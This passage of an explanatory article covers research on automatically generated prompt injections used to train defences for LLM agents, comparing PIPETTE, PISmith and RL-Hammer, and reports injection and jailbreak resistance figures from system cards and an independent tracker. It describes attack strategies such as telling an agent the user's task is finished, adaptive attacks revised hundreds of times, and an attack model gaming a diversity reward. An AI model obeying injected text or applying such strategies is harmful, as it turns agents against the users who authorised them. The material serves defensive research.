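| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but only one difference is large. With 40 tasks, each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the other differences amount to one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually difficult to defend because, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The 47.5% therefore doesn't estimate how often an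 attacker would succeed in general.

The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how useful they will be for training, but the results don't show that a larger collection is harmful. PIPETTE's tool collected 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and gave the best protection in all four comparisons.

He and his colleagues think repetition is part of the reason. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by using the same trick on other tasks. Both tools try to encourage variety by measuring differences in the text, but RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attack model could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. Thousands of injections may therefore contain only a few distinct strategies.

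PIPETTE's tool instead rewards new strategies. One language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a smaller set of recurring strategies. Another model then judges how well the known strategies explain a new injection, which gives a score E from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

A × (1 − E)

where A is again 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A familiar trick in new words has a high E and earns almost nothing. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, so the tool can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

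To test the explanation, the researchers measured how well each tool's growing collection accounted for unfamiliar injections that imitated chat templates. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's average score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score also stopped rising early. This fits the idea that the older tools produced repetitive attacks, but He and colleagues had not checked the scoring model against human judgement. They don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the difference in protection.

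Their approach borrows from research on jailbreaks, which had already found that varied attacks make better training material and had developed a way to break prompts into recurring strategies. So methods for finding attacks can be useful for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, even when the resulting defences differ.

The rest of PIPETTE shows why the defences differ. It trains the agent to check whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves a goal that the user authorised. It also compares how likely the agent would be to produce each token of its response under two instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to obey it:

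log [P(token | told to ignore) / P(token | told to obey)]

Training encourages high-value tokens and discourages low-value ones, so the agent gets feedback on individual parts of its response as well as on whether the whole task succeeded.

With this training, Qwen3-4B followed only 0.5% of the prewritten injections on average and completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Standard adversarial training had made the models less useful, in one case reducing Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 40.2% to 15.5%.

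Attackers who could revise each injection around 250 times did better. On gpt-oss-20b, which already had instruction-hierarchy training, the stronger of two such attacks succeeded on 92.5% of the difficult tasks before PIPETTE and 10.0% afterwards. The attacks used a small language model, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often. For this attack, He and colleagues used the search method of Nasr and colleagues (2025), who reported that strong adaptive attacks can bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

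He et al. evaluated PIPETTE on injections, and there is little reason to expect it to protect as well against jailbreaks. If a malicious user asks for something harmful, every step towards it serves a goal that the user authorised, so the agent would need separate training to recognise that it should refuse.

### Separate scores in system cards

AI companies publish system cards that describe a new model's safety tests. Recent cards measure resistance to jailbreaks and injections separately, using different definitions of success.

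OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra use adversarial requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and count how often the model refuses to give unsafe help. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Another test lets the attacker read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. When n attempts are allowed, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the results measure only the model's own resistance.

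OpenAI tests direct and indirect injections separately, and reports that Astra resisted the direct ones 99.99% of the time. Against indirect injections, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over individual queries. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 discusses safeguards against jailbreaks mainly under cybersecurity, and injection under agent safety. The agent tests leave out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The comparison with Opus 5 sets a high standard. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, the rate within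 15 attempts was 20.0%.

The number of attempts makes a large difference to these figures. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2% and k = 15, this is about 3%. The measured 2.0% is a little lower, perhaps because of rounding or because the successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. Astra's failure rate per query therefore can't be compared with Claude's rate within 15 attempts, and the test material also differed.

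The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 also had a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result for Anthropic's own software, but the true rate may not be zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could be about 2% and still produce no successes in 129 trials.

Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that gives independent results for several companies' models. It too reports injection separately from safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate reported, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. In the misuse tests, safeguards weakened when attackers persisted. Zico Kolter, Gray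 Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.
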